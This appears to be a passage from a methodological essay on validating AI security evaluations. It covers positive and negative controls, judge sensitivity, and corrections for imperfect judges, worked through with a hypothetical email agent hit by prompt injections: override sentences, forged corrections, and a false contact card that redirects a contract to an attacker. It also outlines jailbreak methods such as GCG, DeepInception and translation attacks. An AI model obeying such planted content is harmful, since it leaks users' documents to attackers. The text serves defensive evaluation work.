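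A threshold can also depend on the conditions used to set it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The threshold was the highest score among a set of clean models, and the method worked well on models trained with the same recipe. When the researchers trained two clean models at a quarter of the learning rate, however, the models scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. These errors were false alarms, while an evaluator with a near-zero ASR worries about false negatives, but they also went unnoticed until the researchers tested models that differed from those used for calibration.

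### A worked example

The strength of a passed control can be expressed as a likelihood ratio:

P(pass | sound) / P(pass | fault)

The ratio's numerator is the probability that the control passes if the pipeline is sound, and its denominator is the probability that it passes if the pipeline has a relevant fault. Multiplying the prior odds that the pipeline is sound by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. A ratio of 1 means the pass is no evidence.

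Suppose the evaluators of the email agent run two controls on the undefended model. The in-domain control is the override sentence. The out-of-domain control is a shared document with a false contact card for the company's lawyer, which leads the agent to send a contract to the attacker. This attack uses a false fact instead of a command and arrives through a different channel from the training attacks. The evaluators check the attacker's mailbox to confirm that both attacks succeeded.

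The pipeline may be sound, have a general fault that hides nearly all successes, or have a fault limited to unfamiliar attacks, such as the judge's failure to recognize an address behind a contact's name. The prior and pass probabilities in the table below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them using Bayes' theorem.

| State of the pipeline | Prior | In-domain control passes | Out-of-domain control passes | After an in-domain pass | After an out-of-domain pass |
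|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| General fault | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fault limited to unfamiliar attacks | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

If there is a fault, the in-domain control passes with probability (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) / 0.30 = 0.65, which is the average over the two faults, weighted by their priors. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.65, or about 1.5. The same calculation for the out-of-domain control gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.15 = 6.

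The in-domain control is useful almost entirely for ruling out a general fault. It passes just as often with the limited fault as with no fault, so it can't distinguish the two. A pass even slightly raises the probability of the limited fault, from 0.20 to 0.22, because the general fault becomes less likely and the remaining possibilities become proportionally more likely.

What the evaluators really want to know is whether the defended agent resists the forged corrections. Suppose they begin with even odds on this, and that the chance of a pipeline fault doesn't depend on it. Suppose also that a result of 0 in 100 is certain if the agent resists or the pipeline has a relevant fault, and impossible otherwise. If f is the probability of a relevant fault, then after seeing the zero:

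P(agent resists | zero) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × f) = 1 / (1 + f)

With no control, f is 0.30 and the probability that the agent resists is 0.77. A passed in-domain control raises that probability to 0.82, and a passed out-of-domain control raises it to 0.94. "Resists" here means only that the agent ignores these forged corrections, which it might also do without the defense.

However many in-domain controls pass, they can rule out only the general fault. The probability that the pipeline is sound therefore can't rise above 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78, and the probability that the agent resists stays at about 0.82. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for a similar effect among correlated results. If n results have pairwise correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand results carry only about as much information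 as ten independent ones.

### Measuring whether a faulty pipeline would pass

The example's main weakness is that someone has to guess the pass probabilities. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that researchers should measure the denominator of a likelihood ratio instead of assuming it. They are concerned with AI-generated results that look convincing whether or not they are true. If a true result looks convincing 95% of the time and a false one 90%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. If the output must instead identify the correct picture among 100 candidates, a true result might pass 90% of the time and a false one 1%, for a ratio of 90.

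They measure the denominator with a negative control, a case where the thing researchers are looking for is absent. Applying this to positive controls extends their argument. Here the researchers hope to find a sound pipeline, so the negative control is a pipeline with a fault the evaluators deliberately introduced.

In the email example, the evaluators could make ten copies of the pipeline and plant a different limited fault in each. One copy might have a judge that can't look up contact names, and another might have delivery software that skips shared documents. The evaluators would then run each control ten times through every copy and confirm each success in the attacker's mailbox. If the planted fault is in delivery, they would instead count the attempt as one that would have succeeded. If the pipeline records a success in 95 of 100 runs for the override sentence and 20 of 100 for the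 false contact card, this would support the 0.95 and 0.20 in the table.

Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a negative control must go through the whole analysis, including any step where researchers select results, because a control for only one stage underestimates how often a false result would look convincing. They also want researchers to report which kind of absence they tested. For a planted fault, that means saying whether it was in the delivery, the judge or the counting, since a control that detects faulty judges may still pass when the delivery software is broken.

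Evaluators can plant only the faults they think of, so the measurement also has a limited domain. If they overlooked contact names when they wrote the judge, they may overlook them again when they choose which faults to plant. The result estimates performance on the planted faults and may overstate it for others.

Kamitani and Shirakawa note that a more demanding test can also make true results fail, which lowers the numerator. They therefore advise choosing the design with the best ratio instead of the smallest denominator. In the example, if a control were so remote from the test that a sound pipeline recorded it only a quarter of the time, the ratio would be 0.25 / 0.15, or about 1.7, barely better than the in-domain control's.

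### Varied evidence and unreliable instruments

Philosophers of science have studied a more general form of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that more varied supporting evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*). The thesis has exceptions, which help to show when an out-of-domain control is worth the effort.

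The nearest thing to a positive control in this literature is calibration. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) illustrates it with someone who tests an unreliable technique for dating artifacts on artifacts that have their dates carved into them. The paper models an instrument as either fully reliable or no better than a randomizer, which reports a positive result with a fixed probability whatever the truth. If an unreliable instrument would report a positive half the time, two correct positive reports about known cases raise the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.5 to 0.8.

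In the model, an instrument is equally reliable for every object, so a correct date for a carved stone is evidence about how accurately it dates everything else. In-domain controls are weak when reliability varies between objects. Bovens and Hartmann acknowledge that they would need different assumptions for an instrument that accurately measures a feature other than the intended one. An example is a judge that detects the attacker's address in a log when the evaluators want to know who received the invoices.

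Calibrating a judge is riskier when the known cases are themselves uncertain. Suppose each control had a 10% chance of succeeding, and evaluators confirm their controls with a second judge that has a 60% chance of being reliable. An unreliable judge reports success half the time. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if both judges report success on two of these controls, the odds that the original judge is reliable fall to about a quarter of what they were. Two unreliable judges more easily explain agreement on two unlikely successes. Checking the attacker's mailbox avoids this problem because the evaluators don't have to trust another judge.

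Variety in the thesis can mean several things. In one sense, which Claveau and Grenier describe in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, evidence is varied if most of the reasons one piece might be unreliable don't apply to the others. This sense fits positive controls well. Suppose we treat each passed control as a report that the pipeline can detect forged corrections. Two override sentences could then both mislead evaluators because the judge recognizes typed addresses. An override sentence and a false contact card are less likely to share that weakness.

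Even in this sense, variety doesn't always help. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, let r be the probability that an instrument is reliable and a the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. Two positive reports about the same fact are stronger evidence when they come from two independent instruments only if

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

With r = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the left side is −0.12, so two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. If the hypothesis starts at even odds and the fact holds exactly when the hypothesis is true, two reports from one instrument raise its probability to 0.92, compared with 0.91 for two instruments. A randomizer with such a low value of a rarely gives a positive report, so a second positive report from the same instrument is good evidence that it isn't a randomizer.

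This exception gives little support to repeated in-domain controls, because the limited fault is not random. A judge that recognizes typed addresses will repeatedly pass override sentences. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, models unreliable sources as systematically biased rather than random, and finds that fully independent sources do better than fully dependent ones. Claveau and Grenier prove the same result in a more detailed model, where two positive reports always confirm a hypothesis more strongly if the reliability of one is independent of the other's. This is the closest formal support for choosing controls that would fail for different reasons.

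This support is limited, however, because the thesis can still fail if the reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each consequence is 33% likely if the hypothesis is true and 1% likely if it is false. A positive report about one consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 0.79 if it concerns the same consequence, but lowers it to 0.67 if it concerns a different one, because a source biased toward positive reports explains the two reports better than two unlikely consequences both occurring.

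Claveau and Grenier also find numerically that making sources more independent can sometimes weaken confirmation if the sources remain partly dependent. This can happen at any level of initial trust in the sources, given suitable values of the other quantities. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

All these models simplify what an unreliable source is like. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that unreliable instruments in the earlier models provide no relevant information, and develops a model in which a biased instrument can still be partly informative. That is closer to the worked example, where the limited fault lets the out-of-domain control pass 20% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to know whether a particular new control would fail under a fault that the existing controls miss. A control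 that differs from them in wording and channel, but whose success appears in the log in the same way, may add little evidence.

### When in-domain controls are enough

In-domain controls are good at detecting general faults, and they take little time to set up. In the worked example, a sound pipeline is 19 times as likely as one with a general fault to pass an in-domain control, and 18 times as likely to pass the out-of-domain control. If the software inserts no payloads, or the judge crashes and returns "no success" every time, testing an ordinary override sentence on an undefended model will reveal the fault. There is no reason to spend days looking for an unusual attack before trying one from the existing collection.

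An in-domain control also makes a failed out-of-domain control easier to interpret. In the example, if the evaluators run only the out-of-domain control and it fails, the probability of the limited fault is 0.49. If they also run the in-domain control and it passes, that probability rises to 0.68 and the probability of the general fault drops to 0.02, assuming that the two results are independent given the state of the pipeline. The evaluators then know to look at what is unusual about the failed control. If both controls pass, the in-domain one adds much less, raising the probability that the pipeline is sound from 0.933 to 0.940.

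In-domain controls can be enough if the test attacks are in-domain too. For example, a developer may only want to know whether a new version of the email agent still resists override sentences. A fault limited to unfamiliar attacks could not affect that test, so only the general fault is relevant. With the same figures, the probability that the agent resists override sentences after a result of 0 in 100 is 0.91 if no control was run and 0.99 if either control passed.

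The out-of-domain control would be a worse choice for this test. It fails about 32% of the time in the example, and about half of those failures come from the limited fault, which does not affect override sentences. The developer could spend a long time repairing that fault without changing the result, though the pipeline would need the repair before anyone used it to test forged corrections.

A more serious objection is that the worked example's conclusion depends on invented fault probabilities. The next table keeps the prior probability of a general fault at 0.10 and varies the prior probability of a fault limited to unfamiliar attacks. The pass probabilities are unchanged, and the test attacks are again forged corrections.

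| Prior probability of the limited fault | P(agent resists), no control | After an in-domain pass | After an out-of-domain pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

If limited faults don't occur, the two controls are equally useful, and if the probability of a limited fault is 5%, the difference is small. The difference is largest when evaluators have reason to expect a limited fault, for example because the judge uses a separate rule for each attack family. With the original priors, the out-of-domain control loses its advantage if it would pass about 90% of the time despite the limited fault. This could easily happen with an attack that is new to the defense but leaves the same trace in the log as an override sentence.

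There are no good estimates of how common limited faults are. The published examples come from papers that went looking for defects, and evaluators who find nothing wrong have less reason to write about it. *PISmith* is a counterexample. It compared its judge with human labels because the attack model's prompts might have had patterns that were rare in the judge's training data, and an in-domain control would miss a fault of that kind. In all four disagreements, the judge had accepted a response that the people considered only a partial or ambiguous success, so it missed none of the successes in the sample. For that judge and those attacks, the fault was absent or rare, and an in-domain control would have been nearly as informative as an out-of-domain one.

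## Whether judges recognize success by unfamiliar attacks

In-domain controls are much weaker than out-of-domain ones only if a pipeline can work on one kind of attack and fail on another. The best evidence that judges can do this comes from jailbreak research, in which a judge reads a harmful request and a model's response and decides whether the attack succeeded. Researchers then compare its decisions with those of people who read the same responses.

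A judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success. A judge with many false positives, like the faulty scoring rule that Shaw found, has low specificity, which is the probability that it reports no success when none has occurred. When the ASR is near zero, the main concern is low sensitivity, meaning that the judge misses real successes.

### How attacks change the responses

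Some attacks change the format of the response. DeepInception prompts the model to write a science-fiction story with several characters and nested layers, so harmful instructions may appear as dialogue. Other attacks hide the request in source code, and the response may also be code.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested a translation attack by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translating the responses back into English. Of the 50 Vicuna responses it reviewed, 31 only translated the request instead of answering it. These responses contain no refusal, so a judge that looks for phrases such as "I can't help" will count them as successes.

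Attacks can also make a response less coherent. GCG, for example, uses an automated search to find a string of text that makes the model more likely to begin its response with an agreeable phrase, and the string often makes no sense. Some defenses also reduce coherence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that Circuit Breakers trains models to answer unsafe requests with meaningless text, which may make their output harder to judge.

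Finally, a model may comply only in part. The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal a score of 0 and rates any other response from 1 to 5 on both specificity and convincingness, then adds the two ratings, subtracts 2 and divides by 8. A response rated 3 on both gets 0.5, which is a failure in studies that require a score above 0.5, though someone who counts any partial compliance as a success would disagree. The attack therefore affects the verdict through how fully the model complies, even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

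### Judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined how much these changes matter. It tested five attacks on four open models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attacks were GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge, PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the prompt), Best-of-N (which tries many slightly altered prompts), and repeatedly sampling responses to the plain request.

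The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and paid outside labelers to label another 4,272. Labels ranged from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and responses labeled 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. They then compared the human labels with the decisions of four published judges.

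Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the decision threshold didn't help much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, another judge, JailJudge, had an AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

These judges would do better in an ordinary evaluation than the phrase "coin flip" suggests. To save effort, the researchers labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful, which removed most of the refusals that any judge can recognize. They also balanced harmful and harmless responses for the main comparison. Both choices make the test harder than judging every response from a typical attack run.

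Because of the same filter, the study provides much more evidence about false positives than about missed successes. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its other figures support these counts.) Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts at one request, which gives a judge many opportunities for a false positive. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

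Their correction multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. This can lower the rate but never raise it, so a rate of zero stays at zero. It can't recover a success that StrongREJECT missed, because no person saw that response.

Adding more judges may not solve the problem either. When three of the four judges misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with people.

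### Evidence of missed successes

To measure a judge's sensitivity, researchers need human labels for the responses it rejected as well as those it accepted. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a panel of three automated judges with human labels on 600 responses. The panel agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, for a sensitivity of about 0.76. It missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. This breakdown is by subject rather than attack family, but it shows that a single sensitivity figure can hide large variation.

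Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely produced successful attacks in preliminary runs, so the leaderboard's researchers drew 100 responses at random from each instead of balancing successes and failures as they did for the other models. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a random sample of 100 contains about one success, which is too few to estimate a judge's sensitivity. Missed successes are therefore hardest to study in models with a near-zero ASR, where they could change the conclusion most. Testing the judge on a set of known successes avoids this problem.

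*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges using human labels for two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 request-response pairs, including refusals, from five attacks on four models. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses, with no refusals, from eight attacks on GPT-4o mini, and people labeled 73 of them successes. Five of the judges use a general-purpose language model. Mu used the same model for all five so that differences in their results would come mainly from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, the HarmBench judge, is a classifier trained for this task.

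JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, did best on both datasets, with 92.3% accuracy on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. For three judges, Mu's published rates are enough to work out how many errors of each kind they made on JailMeter-Eva.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes missed, of 73 | False positives, of 257 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
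| JADES | 95.2% | 6 | 10 | 0.92 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 8 | 15 | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 18 | 30 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity here. A judge that always answered "no success" would be right about 257 of the 330 responses, so it would have 78% accuracy and zero sensitivity. In an evaluation where attacks almost never succeed, its accuracy would be close to 100%.

Judges did much better in Mu's study than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The HarmBench judge, for instance, was right 88.3% of the time on JailbreakQR. Refusals make that dataset easier, but they can't fully explain the gap, since JADES and StrongREJECT also did well on JailMeter-Eva, which has no refusals. The studies used different models, attacks and ways of selecting responses, and their labelers may have had different standards for success. Mu also warns that each dataset comes from researchers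 who proposed one of the six judges, so the dataset and that judge may share assumptions about what counts as a success.

Neither study settles whether judges miss more successes by unfamiliar attacks than by familiar ones. Mu set out to examine consistency across attack families but reports only totals for each dataset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* breaks accuracy down by attack, but accuracy counts missed successes and false positives together.

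### Disagreement between judges

The clearest example of a zero success rate that depends on the judge comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. It tested eight attacks on three models with the same 50 requests, or 150 cases per attack. It scored the responses with three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions.

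| Attack | Refusal-phrase search | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

The classifier recorded no successes for DeepInception in 150 cases, while the language model recorded 56. Yet the classifier counted far more translation attacks as successes than the language model did. Checking that the classifier could report successes by translation attacks would therefore not have warned an evaluator that it would report none for DeepInception.

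This looks like a fault limited to one attack family, but the study can't confirm it. It had no independent human labels, so the classifier may have missed real successes, or the language model may have counted too many fictional responses as successes. The two judges may also use different definitions of success. When an attack produced several responses, the procedure for choosing which one to judge also differed, but DeepInception produced only one per request.

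Human labels help only if researchers compare them with a judge's decisions response by response. The paper warns that a judge's ASR can match the human one while the two disagree about individual responses. Suppose people find 10 successes in 100 responses and a judge also reports 10, but only 5 responses are in both sets. Both rates are 10% because the judge's 5 false positives offset the 5 successes it missed. If the judge also missed half of a different attack's successes but reported no false positives, its ASR would be half the true rate.

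*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) found similar disagreement on a much larger scale. The study ran 10 attacks on 25 models and had both the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges score about 5.27 million responses. HarmBench generally reported the higher ASR, as expected from its looser definition of success, but the gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The difference in strictness could explain some of this variation if certain attacks produce more partial compliance. Without human labels, the study can't distinguish this from judge error.

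A judge's error rate can also differ between models. In published results on the StrongREJECT requests, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe in about 87.5% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 78.9%, a highly significant difference. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant. The judge had wrongly rated more of Claude's responses as unsafe. A judge that missed successful attacks more often on one model than another could similarly distort a comparison between a defended model and an undefended one.

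### Noise before the judge

Even a perfect judge can't detect successes that an error in the attack prevented. Beyer and colleagues give an example with Llama 2, which begins its responses with an invisible whitespace token. GCG searches for text that makes the model produce a chosen opening. If the researcher leaves the token out of that opening, the search becomes harder. On 100 requests, the correct version succeeded 91% of the time and the faulty one 63%. The error is easy to miss because the software removes the token when it displays the response.

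Small, reasonable choices in an evaluation can also change its results. The same attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on the chat format, numerical precision and rules about which characters the attack could use. Without a system prompt, it succeeded only 47% of the time. Beyer and colleagues also criticize the common practice of testing only a model's most likely response, because a model that looks safe in such a test may produce harmful responses when its output is sampled, as it is in deployed chatbots.

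Sample size also adds uncertainty. If an attack succeeds in 75 of 150 cases, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even with a perfect attack and judge. Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't solve any of these problems.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true success rate from the rate it reports. The judge reports two groups of attempts as successes, the real successes it detects and the failures it wrongly accepts:

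observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and the true rate is 10%, it will report a rate of 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 36%. The correction then gives (0.36 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 10%.

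The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose reports are unrelated to the truth. The correction requires J to be positive and becomes unstable as J approaches 0. On balanced data, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the HarmBench judge's 45% accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* corresponds to a J of −0.10. This kind of correction therefore can't fix an ASR based on that judge for that model and attack.

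In the email example, the judge reported 0 successes in 100 attempts. If its specificity is perfect, the formula reduces to the observed rate divided by the sensitivity, so the best estimate of the true rate is zero at any sensitivity above zero. But a lower sensitivity raises the largest true rate compatible with the result.

With 100 independent attempts and no recorded successes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the recorded success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3.0%. At any higher rate, the chance of recording no successes would be below 5%. (The earlier figure of 3.7% was the top of a two-sided Wilson interval.) Dividing the 3.0% bound by the judge's sensitivity gives a bound on the true success rate.

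| Sensitivity | Where the value comes from | Upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Perfect judge | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | Invented, for familiar attacks | 3.1% |
| 0.89 | *AI Security Leaderboard*, cybersecurity | 3.3% |
| 0.67 | *AI Security Leaderboard*, biology | 4.4% |
| 0.30 | Invented, for unfamiliar attacks | 9.8% |
| 0 | Judge that never detects these successes | No useful bound |

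Accounting for the measured sensitivities changes the bound only modestly. Missed successes make a count of zero successes much less reassuring only if a judge's sensitivity is well below the overall figures in these studies, as it may have been for the classifier and DeepInception.

Assuming perfect specificity is cautious here. If the judge produced false positives, some of the 3.0% would be failed attacks, and the bound on real successes would be lower. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, for example, the bound would be about 1.0%.

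The bounds in the table also assume that the judge's sensitivity is known exactly. Suppose evaluators gave the judge 20 known successes and it detected 6, for an estimated sensitivity of 0.30. The 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.54, and dividing 3.0% by these values gives upper bounds of about 25% and 5.4%. This is only a rough check on how much the bound depends on the 20 controls. Lee and colleagues provide a formula for a single interval that includes uncertainty from both the test and the labeled examples.

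### Which sensitivity to use

The evaluators of the email agent could measure their judge's sensitivity on override sentences, because they have many successful examples. Suppose the judge detects 95% of successes in which the agent types the attacker's address and none in which it uses a saved contact's name. Almost all successful override sentences lead to a typed address, so the measured sensitivity is about 0.95. If 68% of successful forged corrections lead to a saved contact, the judge's sensitivity for forged corrections is 0.32 × 0.95, or about 0.30. Using 0.95 for these attacks, the evaluators would report an upper bound of 3.1% instead of 9.8%.

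Lee and colleagues state that their correction requires the judge to be as likely to recognize a success in the labeled examples as in the test, an assumption that fails in this case. Successes don't need to be equally common in both. In their simulations, the correction remained accurate when the share of correct answers ranged from 25% to 75% in the labeled data and stayed at 50% in the test. A set of controls made up entirely of successes can therefore be used to measure sensitivity, if the judge can detect them as easily as successes by the test attacks.

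Results on exam questions suggest that this assumption can fail in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to grade answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. One judge's J on math questions was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, but on biology questions it was 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In a simulation, the shared correction did worse than the judge's raw reports when the difference in J was large enough.

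Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could plausibly be zero. Even then, a shared correction may not be safe, because a real difference may not show up in a small sample. For attacks, the same advice would mean measuring sensitivity separately for each family. This requires confirmed successes from families outside the defense's training, the same cases evaluators would use as out-of-domain controls.

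No study discussed here measures a judge's sensitivity in that way. Such a study would have to choose a defense, identify the attacks used to build it, collect confirmed successes from other attack families and count how many the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes defenses added to a model. Beyer and colleagues include defended models in their comparison but lack human labels. They recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defense check about 100 outputs by hand. This can uncover false positives quickly, but if the defense works as well as its developers hope, a random 100 outputs will contain few or no successes.

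These studies are also about judges that read text, while the email agent's judge searches a log for an address. Singh and Srinivasa used another rule-based judge, and the base64 disclosures imply that its sensitivity was about 0.63. No comparable figure exists for forged corrections, so the 0.30 in the table and the 20% pass rate assumed earlier for an unfamiliar control are still guesses.

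## Choosing an out-of-domain control and reading its result

A control that is far from the training attacks may be just as far from the test attacks. Passing it would then show that the pipeline can detect one unusual attack, but would provide little evidence about the test attacks. The false contact card in the earlier worked example has this problem because it reaches the email agent in a shared document, whereas the forged corrections arrive by email. If the software that puts emails into the test inbox stopped working, no forged correction would arrive, but the contact card control would still pass.

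This is a good reason not to choose a control simply because it is strange. But a control can be new to the defense and still go through the pipeline in the same way as the test attacks, because the defense and the pipeline depend on different features of an attack. The email agent's fine-tuning affects how it reacts to what an email says. The delivery software handles where the text goes, and the judge handles the record of what the agent did.

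### Two requirements

Two requirements follow from the earlier argument about faults, though no AI security standard sets them out together.

The control must be independent of the defense's training, so it must come from outside the defense's domain. It should also be independent of the judge's development, because a control used to write the judge's rules will pass for that reason alone.

The control must also use the same delivery channel, turn structure and judge as the test attacks, because it can reveal faults only in the parts of the pipeline it passes through. If the test attacks plant an instruction in one turn that takes effect in the next, an evaluation that stops recording after the first turn would miss every success. A control that succeeds in the first turn would not expose this fault. The judge should also receive the same kind of evidence from the control as from the test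 attacks. If successful forged corrections leave a contact's name in the log, the control's successes should leave a name there too.

Evaluators should choose a control that works for a different reason than the attack. If the control persuades the agent in the same way as the forged corrections, a defense that stops the corrections will probably stop the control too, and the evaluators will have no success to detect.

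Sometimes the requirements conflict. If a filter screens web pages but not emails, an attack may be outside its domain only because it arrives by email. Evaluators can't use that attack to check a test in which everything arrives through web pages. They may then need several controls, each covering part of the pipeline.

### Laboratory controls and substitute signals

Medical laboratories combine the same two requirements. A test kit usually includes calibrators, samples of known concentration that set the instrument's scale, and controls that check its readings. *Lot-to-Lot Variance in Immunoassays* reports that manufacturers typically make both from the same ingredients by the same process. If the material degrades, both shift by the same amount, so the control looks normal while patients' results drift. The paper calls such controls "pseudo controls". It also mentions unpublished data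 from in-house tests in which the kit controls and calibrators remained stable while a panel of serum samples failed.

*Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* explains that the 2012 edition of ISO 15189, an international standard for medical laboratories, recommends controls that don't come from the kit's supplier. But the standard also asks for materials as similar as possible to patient samples. A control is commutable if it behaves like a patient sample when tested. *External quality control in laboratory medicine* describes a Dutch program in which laboratories measured six enzymes in a commutable control and in the usual one. The spread of their results was 2.2–4.9% of the average with the commutable control and 4.6–10.8% with the usual one, so some of the apparent disagreement between laboratories probably came from the control.

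Two other points in the recommendations apply to attack evaluation. A control that doesn't behave like a patient sample is still acceptable for some purposes if it is more sensitive to problems than the samples are, and concentrations in controls should be close to the levels at which doctors make decisions. For a judge, the equivalent of the second point is to use an attack that barely counts as a success, since a judge may catch a blatant success and miss a subtle one.

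Physicists have argued about how well a substitute signal can stand in for a real one. Around 1970, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminum bars, but other groups with their own detectors found none. Some of these groups sent electrical pulses into their bars to show that their detectors would have registered a wave. The sociologist Harry Collins objected that this test assumes a pulse affects the detector the way a gravitational wave would, which nobody could check without having detected a wave.

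In what Collins calls the experimenter's regress, scientists trust an instrument because it gives good results and trust the results because the instrument is good. He concludes that calibration alone can't validate a result, and that scientists escape the regress through agreement that comes from outside the experiment. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replies that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them (*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* sets out both positions). He adds that Weber's critics analyzed their data by Weber's preferred method as well as their own, and still found nothing.

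Collins is right that evaluators can't prove that the control resembles a successful forged correction. To do that, they would need a confirmed success by a forged correction against the defended agent, and then they wouldn't need a substitute. But they can remove particular differences that someone thinks might matter, as Weber's critics did. If a skeptic suspects that forged corrections leave a trace in the log that the control doesn't, the evaluators can look for a control that leaves that trace.

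### Choosing a control for the email agent

The evaluators of the email agent begin by listing its domain. The developers tell them about the two training families, which are override sentences and forged task completions. Suppose the developers also say they chose the final version of the model using a public benchmark of fake messages from administrators. The evaluators add that family to the list, along with the examples used to write the judge.

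Next, the evaluators compare candidates with the list and the forged corrections. They still assume that most successful corrections would go through a saved contact.

| Candidate | Outside the defense's domain? | Same channel, turns and trace as the forged corrections? |
|---|---|---|
| Override sentence in Portuguese | Doubtful, since only the language is new | No, the agent types the address |
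| Instruction that waits for the user to say "thanks" | At least partly | No, it needs a second turn |
| False contact card in a shared document | Yes | No, it arrives through another channel |
| False contact card in an email | Yes | Yes |

In the last candidate, the user asks the agent to send a contract to the company's new lawyer, whose address is not on file. An email in the inbox contains a contact card that lists the attacker's address as the lawyer's. The agent saves the card and sends the contract to the contact saved under the lawyer's name.

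A forged correction works only if the agent replaces an address it already has. The contact card only supplies a missing address, so it may work on an agent that resists every forged correction. If the evaluators think some corrections would lead the agent to type the address instead, they also need a control that leaves a typed address in the log.

Evaluators have to try a candidate control attack on the agent itself, because its success elsewhere is a poor guide. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published jailbreaks on ten models, using the same judge throughout. Against GPT-5.1, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. Half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Another attack had an ASR of 0% on that model and 100% on Qwen3-14B. The exact rates are uncertain because the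 judge was automated, but they vary far too widely for evaluators to assume that an attack that works on one model will work on another, so they should have several candidates ready.

### Confirming that the control succeeded

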